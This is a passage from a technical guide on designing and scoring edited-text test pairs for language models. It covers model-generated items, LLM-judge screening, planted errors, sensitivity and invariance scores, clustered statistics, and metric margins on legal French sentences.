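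Removing texts that annotators reject can unbalance a template suite, so that a crude rule scores better than guessing. Suppose the suite has 100 texts each with "allowed", "not allowed", "banned" and "not banned", and annotators reject half of the "not banned" texts as unclear. A rule that answers "no" whenever it finds "not", and "yes" otherwise, was right on 200 of 400 texts (50%) before the rejections and is right on 200 of 350 (57%) after them. The designer should rerun the crude rules on the remaining pairs, then add or remove texts until those rules score at chance again.

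## Using language models to write and screen pairs

Writing a test by hand is slow. The reading test about negation in *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) took 36 crowd workers about seven months, with more than 15 rounds of individual feedback. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reports that having a language model write the same kind of test was cheaper by orders of magnitude. Models also write more varied and fluent sentences than templates do.

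A model tends to write text that it handles well and to accept text that resembles its own. If one model, or several from the same company, writes the pairs, checks them and is then tested on them, the scores may be too high.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in translation. Three models each wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated every text into English. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked, out of three, on its own test than on the other two models' tests.

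| Model | It wrote the texts | It wrote the texts and scored the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

When the models did both jobs, each ranked itself first. The effect was strongest in languages that the models write repetitively, so it is probably smaller in English.

The usual remedy is to use a different model family for each job. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) does this, and also has the checking model look only for simple faults such as ambiguity, so that its reasoning errors don't affect which items are kept. Separation is easy to get wrong. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) states that the model that wrote its questions shares no training pipeline with the models tested, but GPT-5 Mini wrote the questions and GPT-5 was one of the models tested.

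### Recreating CondaQA with a model

CondaQA has 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages that contain a negation. Workers edited each passage in three ways and answered the same questions about every version. This is a simplified example, with the question "Could the owner play the guitar after the fire?":

| Version | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The fire destroyed everything except a guitar and a car. | Yes |
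| Paraphrase edit | Only a guitar and a car survived the fire. | Yes |
| Scope edit | The fire destroyed everything, including a guitar, except a car. | No |
| Affirmative edit | The fire destroyed everything, including a guitar and a car. | No |

A paraphrase edit is neutral. A scope edit keeps the negating word but changes what it applies to, and an affirmative edit removes the negation. Scope edits changed the answer for 70.6% of questions and affirmative edits changed it for 77.7%, so neither type is always critical.

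Gill and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best models, to write new questions and edits for CondaQA and for DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic and the order of events. One researcher judged 16 outputs from each promising prompt, revised the prompt, and then judged at least 100 outputs from the best prompt. An output was valid if it followed the original test's guidelines.

| Output | First prompt | Best prompt, larger sample |
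|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 18.7% | 72.8% |
| Paraphrase edits | 75.0% | 96.5% |
| Affirmative edits | 62.5% | 98.2% |
| Scope edits | 0.0% | 88.6% |
| DROP questions | 62.5% | 88.7% |
| DROP edits that add a reasoning step | 12.5% | 65.0% |
| DROP edits that reorder events | 87.5% | 86.0% |

The instructions that had worked for crowd workers produced only three valid CondaQA questions out of 16. A new prompt, which led the model step by step from the negation to its implications, produced six. The researchers then had the model write eight questions per passage and kept the first one that passed several automatic checks, which raised the number to 11. Adding a check to filter out questions that merely restated the negation raised it to 13. Adding examples of different kinds of reasoning reduced the number to six, although the same change helped with DROP.

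Scope edits took ten rounds of revision. One helpful change was having the model write a question whose answer was the thing being negated, then edit the sentence to change that answer. A designer who uses a model to write critical edits can do the same to tie each edit to a question from the start.

Sixteen outputs are too few to judge a prompt. The best DROP prompt scored 16 out of 16, then 88.7% on the larger sample. A prompt that is right 88.7% of the time will score 16 out of 16 about 15% of the time (0.887¹⁶), and a designer who tries many prompts will tend to pick the lucky ones.

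The figures for separate parts also overstate how many complete items are usable. A CondaQA item needs a valid question and three valid edits. If failures are independent, about 61% of the generated items will have all four (0.728 × 0.965 × 0.982 × 0.886).

### Did researchers prefer the generated edits?

Gill and colleagues then asked 16 language researchers to compare generated and human-written edits without knowing which was which. They report that the researchers generally preferred the generated edits, but by small margins. Of 31 pairs of paraphrase edits, the researchers preferred the generated edit in 10 pairs and the human edit in 6, and called the other 15 ties. For scope edits, they preferred the generated version 12 times and the human version 11 times. For DROP edits that add a reasoning step, they preferred the human version by 11 to 6.

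The margins look much larger in a second set of figures, which counts only cases where both the researcher and one of the study's authors judged the generated version valid. That comparison favours the model because it excludes the model's failures but not the crowd workers'.

The researchers were also stricter than the author who had judged the prompts, accepting 64.5% of the same generated scope edits compared with the author's 87.1%. They accepted only 61.3% of the human-written scope edits, so part of the gap comes from how people interpret the guidelines. A designer who is the only person checking generated pairs will probably overestimate how many are good.

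### Easier tests and different rankings

A valid question can still be too easy. According to one CondaQA passage, the southern pole star lies more than a degree from the pole and is barely visible on a clear night. The human-written question asks whether inexperienced sailors could easily use the star to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night. The generated question asks whether the star would be reliable under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas, and a reader can answer that without the passage.

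Gill and colleagues tested five models on both versions to compare their difficulty. They still needed people to establish the correct answers, and paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers. The table gives consistency on CondaQA, the share of questions a model answered correctly for all four versions of the passage.

| Model | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 47.7% |
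| o3-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5% | 38.6% |

Llama came first on the human-written test and last on the generated one. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests are generally easier and can't replace human-written ones even for ranking models.

The evidence on ranking is weak. Each version had only about 44 questions, so Llama's fall is a difference of about six questions. When the researchers put each passage in a separate chat, Llama scored about 28% on the human-written version and 27% on the generated one, and o3-mini came first on both. On DROP questions, the five models ranked in the same order on both versions.

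There is better, but not conclusive, evidence that generated questions are easier. All five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the human-written sample. However, that sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it but 83.1 on 1,000 other human-written DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones.

The CondaQA results also fit the worry about circularity. An OpenAI model wrote the generated version, and all three OpenAI models were more consistent on it than on the human-written version, while Llama and Qwen were not. The same pattern appeared with separate chats. The samples are too small to be conclusive, but the pattern is a good reason to test models from several companies.

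Gill and colleagues recommend model-generated items for large numbers of simple tests and human-written items for complex cases. Most critical edits are simple, so it is reasonable to have a model suggest wordings and fillers for templates, provided a person chooses among them.

### An early pipeline that wrote and filtered

Generated texts can also be harder than the ones they replace. *GPT-HATECHECK* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write new texts for most of the categories in HateCheck, whose templates are very plain. A second model then checked each text against short statements. For a harmless text that negates a hateful one, the statement was "That text contains a negation". If this was true, a program deleted the negating words and the model checked whether the remaining text was hateful.

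This filter reduced 5,874 texts to 4,731. The generated texts repeated fewer phrases than HateCheck's and were often hateful without using slurs. HateBERT, a hate-speech detector of the time, did worse on them than on HateCheck's texts in 10 of the 13 hateful categories and better in one.

Crowd workers checked 951 of the texts before filtering. They agreed fairly well on whether a text was hateful (kappa 0.63), but hardly at all on whether it belonged to its intended category (0.05). Jin and colleagues therefore had one expert judge the categories. The expert accepted 83.28% of the texts before filtering and 88.57% afterwards. Those percentages imply that the filter removed only 74 of the 159 texts the expert rejected, along with 133 that the expert accepted.

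### Screening with two judges

Stricter filters remove more errors, but also more good pairs. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) tested such a filter on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews. Crowd workers had edited each review to change what it implied about the food or the service, and five other workers had labelled both versions. The test used 529 pairs, including 89 in which most of these labellers found that the intended change had not happened.

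Two LLM judges, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, compared the two texts in each pair, presented in random order. The judges weren't told which text was edited or what was supposed to change. The filter accepted a pair only if both judges found the intended change and no change to the other aspect, no other major change of meaning and no loss of fluency.

The gpt-oss model agreed with the majority of workers on whether an aspect had changed in 92% of cases. A single worker agreed with the majority of the other four in 90% to 91%. Qwen agreed with the workers in only 77% to 84%, mostly because it reported changes that they had not.

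Together, the judges rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the pairs they accepted were correct. They also rejected half of the correct pairs. Some of those rejections may be justified, because the workers had not labelled fluency or other changes of meaning.

For a suite of 1,000 pairs with the same proportion of failures, the filter would do this:

| Pairs | Correct | Failed | Share correct |
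|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 830 | 170 | 83% |
| Accepted | 415 | 27 | 94% |
| Rejected | 415 | 143 | 74% |

A designer who wants 1,000 accepted pairs would have to generate about 2,260. Screening is still worthwhile because it improves the labels. For a model whose true sensitivity and invariance are both 90%, measured sensitivity rises from 76% on the unscreened pairs to 85% on the accepted ones.

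The filter's benefit depends on how many pairs are wrong before filtering. Klein deliberately included every failed edit, so the 17% failure rate is higher than usual. If only 5% of 1,000 pairs are wrong, the same filter discards 475 good pairs to remove 42 bad ones.

The loss of good pairs matters more because it isn't random. In a set of biographies, both judges accepted 93% of edits that changed the person's gender, but only 60% of edits that replaced a neutral word with a synonym. Qwen often marked synonym edits as making the text less fluent or changing its meaning. A filter like this could remove far more neutral edits than critical ones. It could also leave mainly the obvious critical edits, as a strict human check can.

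### Planting known errors

Klein also took edits that both judges had accepted, added one deliberate error to each, and asked the judges again. The texts were product reviews and biographies, with 50 examples of each error in each set. The table shows the share that still passed, as a range where Klein used more than one set.

| Planted error | Passed gpt-oss | Passed both judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92–98% | 86–94% |
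| Opinion reversed | 12–14% | 6–8% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 58–68% | 16–18% |
| Person's occupation changed | 6% | 0% |
| Male and female words mixed | 52% | 18% |
| Words garbled | 10–32% | 0–10% |
| Minor fact changed | 52–90% | 52–88% |

The second judge made the most difference on changes of strength, which gpt-oss usually missed. Minor factual changes often passed both judges because Klein's rule allowed them. That would be a serious gap in a critical-edit suite, since the answer to a question may depend on a "minor" fact. The prompt for the judges should therefore include the question and ask whether the edit changes its answer.

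Some of the accepted edits had faults that nobody had planted. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, reviewed 100 of the accepted product-review edits. Half of these added or removed a negation but were meant to leave the opinion unchanged. The models judged 12% to 22% of those negation edits wrong. In one, "one-of-a-kind" had become "not ordinary", which is weaker praise.

A designer can easily plant errors in a template suite, for example by mislabelling some "must" to "shall" pairs as critical. If the judges accept those labels, the filter isn't catching the errors it should.

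### Damage in graded steps

Planted errors can also vary in size. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, had models rewrite correct answers at six levels of damage:

| Level | Change |
|---|---|
| 0 | Paraphrase with the same meaning |
| 1 | Simpler or slightly vaguer wording |
| 2 | A detail left out |
| 3 | A detail replaced with a plausible wrong one |
| 4 | The main person or thing replaced |
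| 5 | A fluent answer that is completely wrong |

Eigler and colleagues wanted to validate metrics, programs that score a text by comparing it with a correct version. A good metric should give lower scores as damage to the text increases. They ranked 28 versions of seven metrics by how well their scores followed the damage levels, then by how well they followed human ratings. They then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

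For questions in Czech, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the model and the prompt. But it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83 on summaries, and from 0.28 to 0.49 on translation from English to Czech. It reached 0.95 on translation from Czech to Ukrainian, partly because one metric ignored most Cyrillic letters and so was easy to rank near the bottom.

Human ratings and a model's damage levels can put metrics in a similar order but give very different estimates of how good each metric is. On the Czech questions, one version of BLEU, a metric that counts shared words, correlated at 0.48 with human ratings but at only 0.09 with one model's damage levels. Versions of the same metric also tend to rank close together, so 28 versions provide less evidence than 28 unrelated metrics would.

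In a critical-edit suite, levels 0 and 1 resemble neutral edits, and levels 3 to 5 resemble critical ones if the question asks about the altered detail. Level 2 may leave the question without an answer. A designer can use the levels to see how small an error the judges notice, but the levels are only instructions to a model, so people still have to check that the model followed them.

### How many pairs people must still label

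Two statistical tests for deciding whether a model can replace annotators need similar numbers of examples. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 examples. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which checks whether adding a model to a panel of annotators lowers their agreement, finds that about 100 examples are often enough. It also recommends repeating the check for each task. The check cannot detect mistakes that the model and the annotators share.

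The labels also let a designer estimate the yield of a larger batch. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both correct a judge's figures for its known errors. Let g be the share of good pairs that the judges accept, b the share of failed pairs they accept, and q the share they accept in the new batch. Then

yield = (q − b) / (g − b).

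With Klein's figures, g is 0.50 and b is 0.16. If the judges accept 40% of a new batch (q = 0.40), the estimated yield is (0.40 − 0.16) / 0.34, or 71%. Because g and b differ by only 0.34, an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimate by about three points. The human labels also need to come from pairs that the designer did not use to write the judges' prompt. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) treats that separation as essential and requires the correction even when the judges agree well with people.

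A reasonable rule is to apply the following steps to each kind of edit separately:

1. If there are 200 pairs or fewer, have people label all of them.
2. If there are more, have at least three people label 100 randomly chosen accepted pairs and 50 rejected ones, without seeing the judges' decisions.
3. If more than five of the 100 accepted pairs are wrong, have people label every accepted pair of that kind, or drop the kind.
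4. If most of the 50 rejected pairs are good, look for a pattern in what the judges rejected, and restore the good pairs that people have confirmed.

Five errors in 100 are consistent with a true error rate of roughly 2% to 11%, so a designer who needs more accurate labels should use a larger sample. For 10,000 pairs divided equally among five kinds of edit, the rule requires people to label 750 pairs if every kind passes. People must label the whole suite of 1,200 texts about duties and freedoms, which has 200 pairs of each kind. Collecting five answers to every text costs about £530, so there is little reason to use a model instead.

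## Scoring the answers

Once people have confirmed the labels, the tester puts every text and its question to the model and compares the two answers in each pair. Let M(t) be the model's answer about the original text t, and M(e(t)) its answer about the edited text. The two main scores are

sensitivity = (critical pairs with M(e(t)) ≠ M(t)) / (all critical pairs)

invariance = (neutral pairs with M(e(t)) = M(t)) / (all neutral pairs)

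Both scores can be perfect even if every answer is wrong.

Some originals may have more edits than others, especially after annotators have rejected a few. Chen and colleagues therefore average the results for each original, then average across originals. Otherwise, a sentence with three hedges to remove would count three times as much as a sentence with one.

### Faithfulness and consistency

*SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes a competition on clinical trials that used an earlier version of these scores. Each system read a report of a breast cancer trial and decided whether a statement followed from it or contradicted it. The organisers turned 500 test statements into 5,000 edited ones. For example, in a statement that a treatment lasts 14 days, "14 days" could become "2 weeks", which keeps the answer, or "3 hours", which reverses it.

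Their consistency score is the same as invariance. Their faithfulness score is narrower than sensitivity, because it includes only the critical pairs where the system was right about the original:

faithfulness = (critical pairs with both answers right) / (critical pairs with the original answer right)

The table shows five of the 25 systems. F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances the two possible answers, and the organisers calculated it only on the unedited statements.

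| System | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| SOLAR | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| SciFive | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| BART | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Mixtral and SciFive did equally well on the unedited statements, but when an edit altered the meaning, Mixtral changed 87% of its right answers and SciFive changed only 28%. BART changed 3% of its right answers when it should have changed them, and 61% of its answers when it should have kept them. A system that judged nearly every edited statement to follow from the report would produce roughly the same pattern as BART.

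A system can also score high on faithfulness by answering "contradiction" to almost everything, because most of the critical edits in this competition turned a statement that followed from the report into one that contradicted it. Suppose a system accepts only ten of the true originals and answers "contradiction" to everything else, including every edited statement. Faithfulness leaves out the originals it got wrong, so its score is 10/10, or 100%. A suite with critical edits in both directions would lower this score, because the system would fail whenever an edit turned a contradiction into a true statement.

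### Why a single score is not enough

Three programs that ignore the text completely have the same average score:

| Program | Sensitivity | Invariance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Changes its answer after every edit | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Flips a coin for every answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Giving one score more weight doesn't help. If invariance counts for 70% of the average, a program that always gives the same answer scores 70%.

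Subtracting the flip rate on neutral pairs from the flip rate on critical pairs, as in the earlier section on controls, gives sensitivity + invariance − 1. This difference is zero for all three programs, so it is a useful check that a model responds to meaning at all. But it is 35 points both for a model with 95% sensitivity and 40% invariance and for one with 65% and 70%. Which of these models is worse depends on the use, since the first would raise a false alarm after most harmless rewordings of a contract and the second would miss about a third of the real changes.

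Chen and colleagues add a rule worth copying. The tester sets a minimum invariance score before the test and reports the results of any model below it as uninterpretable, however high the model's sensitivity.

### Comparing models at the same invariance

One model may have higher sensitivity than another only because it changes its answers more readily. A fair comparison holds invariance constant. This requires a graded answer, such as the probability of "yes" or a score from 0 to 100, which the tester converts into "yes" or "no" with a cut-off. Each cut-off gives a different combination of sensitivity and invariance. Here are invented figures for two models:

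| Invariance | Sensitivity of model A | Sensitivity of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45% | 60% |
| 90% | 55% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 80% |

Suppose A's usual cut-off gives 80% invariance and 70% sensitivity, while B's gives 95% invariance and 60% sensitivity. A looks more sensitive at those settings, even though B is more sensitive than A at any given level of invariance.

Chen and colleagues set a minimum of 90% invariance for LLM judges, but this matched the judges only loosely, since their actual invariance ranged from 90.6% to 97.9%. Some judges used so few grades that the researchers had few cut-offs to choose from, and one had only two usable ones. The tester should therefore report each model's actual invariance next to its sensitivity. It is also safer to choose the cut-offs on half of the templates and calculate the scores on the other half, because a cut-off can look good by luck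 on the pairs used to choose it.

With plain "yes" or "no" answers, the tester can rank two models only if one is at least as good as the other on both scores.

### Changing to the right answer

Sensitivity gives credit for any change, including a change from one wrong answer to another. For example, take 200 originals, each with one critical and one neutral edit, and yes/no questions. The model changes its answer on 120 of the critical pairs, 100 of them correctly, and on 30 of the neutral pairs. The full results might be:

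| Answer to the original | Answer to the edited text | Critical pairs | Neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | 145 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 25 |

On a critical pair, the model's answer changes when both answers are right or both are wrong. On a neutral pair, it changes when exactly one of them is right. The scores are:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
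|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Invariance | 170 / 200 | 85% |
| Critical pairs with both answers right | 100 / 200 | 50% |
| Neutral pairs with both answers right | 145 / 200 | 72.5% |
| Faithfulness | 100 / 160 | 62.5% |
| Accuracy on originals | 160 / 200 | 80% |
| Accuracy on critical edits | 120 / 200 | 60% |

Sensitivity is ten percentage points higher than the share of critical pairs with both answers right. The difference comes from the 20 pairs where the model gave different answers but had them the wrong way round.

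Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TwinPast*, separate noticing a change from answering correctly in a test of models that watch video. Each of their 350 pairs consists of two videos with the same ending, question and answer options but different earlier events, so the correct answers differ. If D is the share of pairs that get two different valid answers, and C is the share of those pairs with both answers right, then

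share of pairs with both answers right = D × C.

In the worked example, D is 60% and C is 100/120, or 83.3%, so their product is 50%. The two factors help locate a failure. The real-time version of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which processes video as it arrives, got both answers right on 49% of pairs, against 83% for the ordinary version. Most of that gap came from D (57% against 89%) rather than C (86% against 93%), which means the real-time version mainly failed to distinguish the two videos.

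A model can get some pairs right by luck. Suppose the correct answers to a pair are X then Y, and a model answers X with probability p and Y with probability q, regardless of the text. It will answer X then Y with probability pq, and Y then X with the same probability. Random variation therefore produces as many reversed pairs as correct ones on average, so the share of reversed pairs is an estimate of the share that are correct by luck. In the worked example, subtracting the 20 reversed pairs from the 100 correct ones leaves 80, or 40% of all critical pairs. This estimate is cautious because some reversed pairs may be genuine misreadings.

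### Requiring both answers to be right

The share of pairs with both answers right is a stricter score than accuracy. *MME* (2023), a test for models that interpret images, asks two yes/no questions about each picture, one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". Random guessing gets 50% of questions right but only 25% of pairs, because ½ × ½ = ¼. A program that always answers "yes" also gets 50% of questions right, but none of the pairs.

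Requiring both answers in a pair to be correct can greatly lower a weak model's score. In the video test, VideoLLM-online answered 40.9% of single questions correctly but got both answers right on only 0.9% of pairs, because it almost always gave both videos the same answer.

The rule is much easier to satisfy on neutral pairs. A program that always answers "yes" gets both texts right whenever the correct answer is "yes", so it scores 50% on these pairs in a balanced suite. Critical and neutral pairs therefore need separate scores here too. The tester can also require the program to answer every version of an original correctly. With the six texts in the example about drivers, a program that flips a coin for each answer would succeed 1/64 of the time, or about 1.6%.

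The pair score partly depends on ordinary accuracy. Johnson and Marasović (2023) work out the range of pair scores possible at a given accuracy in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* With *n* pairs and *a* correct answers in total, the number of fully correct pairs is at least *a* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most *a*/2, rounded down. The model in the worked example gave 280 correct answers on the 200 critical pairs, so it had to get between 80 and 140 pairs fully correct.

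To judge where a model falls in this range, they count the ways of spreading its right answers over the pairs. The share of arrangements with exactly c fully correct pairs is

P(c | a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The first factor chooses the fully correct pairs. The second chooses the pairs with one right answer, and the third chooses which answer in each of them is right. With two pairs and two right answers, for example, there are six arrangements. Two of them put both right answers in the same pair, and four put one in each pair. Adding up the shares for the model's own number of fully correct pairs and every lower number gives its *relative consistency*.

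Two models tested on Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets show the difference this makes. Both got about 17% of pairs fully right, but one had an accuracy of 55.3% and the other 40.1%. The first model's relative consistency was almost zero, and the second's was 97.8%. The first model got both texts right in far fewer pairs than its accuracy would produce by chance, which happens when a model tends to give both texts the same answer. A high relative consistency is weaker evidence than a low one, because the formula assumes that every text is equally hard. If some pairs are easy and others hard, right answers will cluster in the easy pairs anyway.

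Wang and Song question whether the pair score adds anything for accurate models. On published pairs of edited texts, the pair score (the share of pairs with both answers right) was within 0.8 percentage points of the product of the two separate accuracies. But there was little room for a difference, since a model that gets 95% of both the originals and the edited texts right must have a pair score between 90% and 95%, and the product is 90.25%. The pair score is more useful for models that make many errors, and for families of edits that even good models often get wrong.

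### Pairs from one template are not independent

Statisticians adjust for the overlap between pairs from one template with the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the average number of pairs per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten pairs per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. A set of 200 pairs is then worth 200/5.5, or about 36 independent ones.

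Having fewer effective pairs makes a score less precise. If 200 pairs were independent, a sensitivity of 60% would have a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval from 53% to 67%. With 36 effective pairs, the standard error is 8.1 points and the interval runs from 44% to 76%.

More fillers barely help. The table keeps the correlation at 0.5:

| Templates | Pairs per template | Total pairs | Worth in independent pairs |
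|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 133 |

With 20 templates, the total can never exceed 40, however many fillers the designer adds.

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for groups of related questions. On the reading test DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, the adjusted error was 3.05 times as large. On MGSM, which gives each maths problem in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. Solving the formula for the correlation gives very roughly 0.5 for DROP and 0.3 for MGSM. Pairs from one template are probably at least as similar to each other as questions about one passage are.

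Large suites have the same problem. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) generated 6,684 pairs of stories from 115 templates to test whether models share human illusions about time. They warn that the effective sample is smaller than the number of pairs. If results from the same template had a correlation of 0.5, the 6,684 pairs would be equivalent to about 226 independent ones.

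### Resampling by template

A tester can obtain an interval without estimating the correlation, using a method called the bootstrap:

1. From the 20 templates, draw 20 at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some templates will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include all the pairs from each drawn template, both critical and neutral, as often as the template appears.
3. Calculate sensitivity, invariance and any other score.
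4. Repeat 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each score is its interval.

Wang and Song tested whether replacing one group with another changed a model's verdict on a hateful sentence, and they drew whole templates to compute the interval. Drawing single pairs would have treated pairs from the same template as independent and made the interval too narrow. For Hy4 Preview, the verdict differed between groups on 10.5% of templates, with an interval from 7.4% to 13.8%.

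To compare two models, the tester should use the same draws for both and calculate the difference in their scores on each draw. The same templates tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variation cancels in the difference. If each model's score has a standard error of 8 points and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 8 points. Treating the scores as unrelated would make it 11.3 points.

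Asking the model the same question several times reduces random variation in its answers, but the tester should average the repeats before calculating the scores, because repeats are not new pairs. Miller also advises against setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero just to reduce noise. A temperature of zero can make a model that gives an answer 60% probability choose that answer every time, which changes what is being tested.

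Twenty templates are few even for these methods. According to *GYROval*, standard errors that adjust for groups tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups. *Position* (2025) argues that the usual formulas, including the adjusted ones, are unreliable for small evaluations. Of the methods it considers for grouped questions, it recommends only a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. The bootstrap also fails when a model makes no errors, because every resample then gives 100%. If a model passes all 20 templates, a failure rate of up to about 14% of templates is still plausible.

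The choice of group to resample also matters. If the 20 templates are different wordings of only two workplace rules, resampling templates shows how much the score might vary with new wordings of those rules, but gives almost no information about how the model would score on a third rule.

### Scorers that return a number

A publisher of simplified legal texts might use a similarity metric to check that each new clause means the same as the original. The metric returns a number, so the tester has to measure how far that number falls after an edit that changes the meaning. Developers usually make two simpler checks, which even a program that only counts shared words passes: a sentence paired with itself should get the highest score, and a sentence paired with an unrelated one should get the lowest.

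*LexFlip*, which Baral released in September 2026, adds a third check. It contains 373 small edits, mostly one-word changes, to sentences from two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code. Each edit is meant to reverse or substantially change the sentence's legal effect. The original and edited sentences share 93% of their words on average. A program removed edits that produced bad French.

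For an original sentence s, its edited version s′ and an unrelated sentence u, the metric m has the margin

margin = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u)).

The margin is the drop in score caused by the edit, divided by the difference between the metric's scores for identical and unrelated sentences. A margin of 0 means that the reversed sentence scores the same as an identical one, and a margin of 1 means that it scores the same as an unrelated one. One version of BERTScore, which compares the words of two sentences by their embeddings, gave 1.000 to identical sentences, 0.982 to reversed ones and 0.193 to unrelated ones. Its margin is (1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193), or 0.022.

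The last column of the table is based on a separate set of simplified insurance clauses. It shows how well each score correlated with law students' ratings of whether the clauses kept their original meaning.

| Scorer | Reversed sentence | Margin | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.265 | 0.670 | 0.395 |
| LLM judge | 0.632 | 0.370 | 0.755 |
| Shared words | 0.928 | 0.079 | 0.303 |
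| LaBSE (embeddings) | 0.972 | 0.039 | 0.409 |
| BERTScore with FlauBERT | 0.979 | 0.035 | 0.482 |
| BERTScore with CamemBERTv2 | 0.982 | 0.022 | 0.291 |
| Difference in length | 0.997 | 0.011 | 0.641 |

All seven embedding metrics had margins between 0.022 and 0.039. Two-way entailment did far better. It uses a model to estimate whether each sentence implies the other, and takes the lower estimate. But it would fail the usual checks, because its average score for a sentence paired with itself was only 0.78.

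The margins also varied by type of edit. These are averages over 13 scorers:

| Edit | Items | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "not" | 21 | 0.333 |
| Before ↔ after | 9 | 0.272 |
| Multiply an amount by ten | 21 | 0.256 |
| Must → may | 82 | 0.241 |
| May → must | 111 | 0.167 |
| All → some | 42 | 0.153 |
| And ↔ or | 53 | 0.069 |
| Insurer ↔ insured | 14 | 0.035 |

Swapping the insurer and the insured can change who has to pay, but it hardly affected the scores.

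### The judge's rubric and the human ratings

The LLM judge, DeepSeek's chat model, gave identical sentences 10 out of 10 and reversed sentences 6.69. It was instructed to deduct one point for each legal error, so a single reversal could lower the score only slightly. When Baral varied the instructions, the margin was 0.421 with a prompt that followed this rubric closely and 0.687 with a bare instruction. Repeating the same prompt changed the margin by only 0.002, so random variation doesn't explain the difference. A low score from a judge may therefore reflect its rubric more than its ability to read. The judge also scored changes from "must" to "may" lower (4.72) than changes from "may" to "must" (8.02).

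The human ratings came from five law students, who read 297 insurance clauses and a model's simplified versions of them. The difference in length between a clause and its simplified version predicted the ratings better than any embedding or entailment metric, and only the LLM judge did better. The students' rubric deducted a point for each error, and the most common error was leaving something out, which makes a text shorter. A metric can therefore match these ratings well without detecting a change from "must" to "may". The clearest example is the length measure, which has the smallest margin in the table.

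The ratings are also an uncertain standard. Three students' ratings averaged 7.61 out of 10, and the other two students' averaged 4.34. One student's ratings had a correlation of 0.597 with the average of the other four. The judge's correlation of 0.755 is higher, but this doesn't show that it is better than a lawyer, because an average of several people's ratings is easier to predict than one person's.

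### How far to trust the margins

Baral's own, unchecked labels are reasonably trustworthy for edits that remove "not" or multiply a sum by ten. They are less trustworthy for edits involving "and" and "or", which belong to Baral's second tier but are still included in the main margins. Swaps between "must" and "may" make up 193 of the 373 items, so the overall figures depend heavily on one pair of words.

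The lack of neutral edits is a more serious problem. The margin measures sensitivity, but *LexFlip* has no matching measure of invariance. The entailment metric might fall almost as far after a harmless paraphrase, in which case its 0.670 would mean little. Baral also suggests that the metric may do well because its training data contained many similar contrasts of negation and quantity.

The low margins also need a control, because a fall of 0.022 could still be useful if harmless paraphrases caused a smaller one. All seven embedding metrics ranked the identical sentence above the reversed one every time. The embedding models in Li and colleagues' study usually placed a paraphrase closer to the original than a negated sentence, but that study used other models and sentences, so its result may not hold for legal French.

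To separate the effect of changed meaning from that of rewording, a designer can add a paraphrase p of each sentence and calculate a second margin, with m(s, p) in place of m(s, s′). If the entailment metric's margin for paraphrases were 0.10, its 0.670 would be strong evidence that it responds to legal meaning, but a paraphrase margin of 0.60 would mean that most of the fall came from the rewording.

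## Reading results: questions with a negation added

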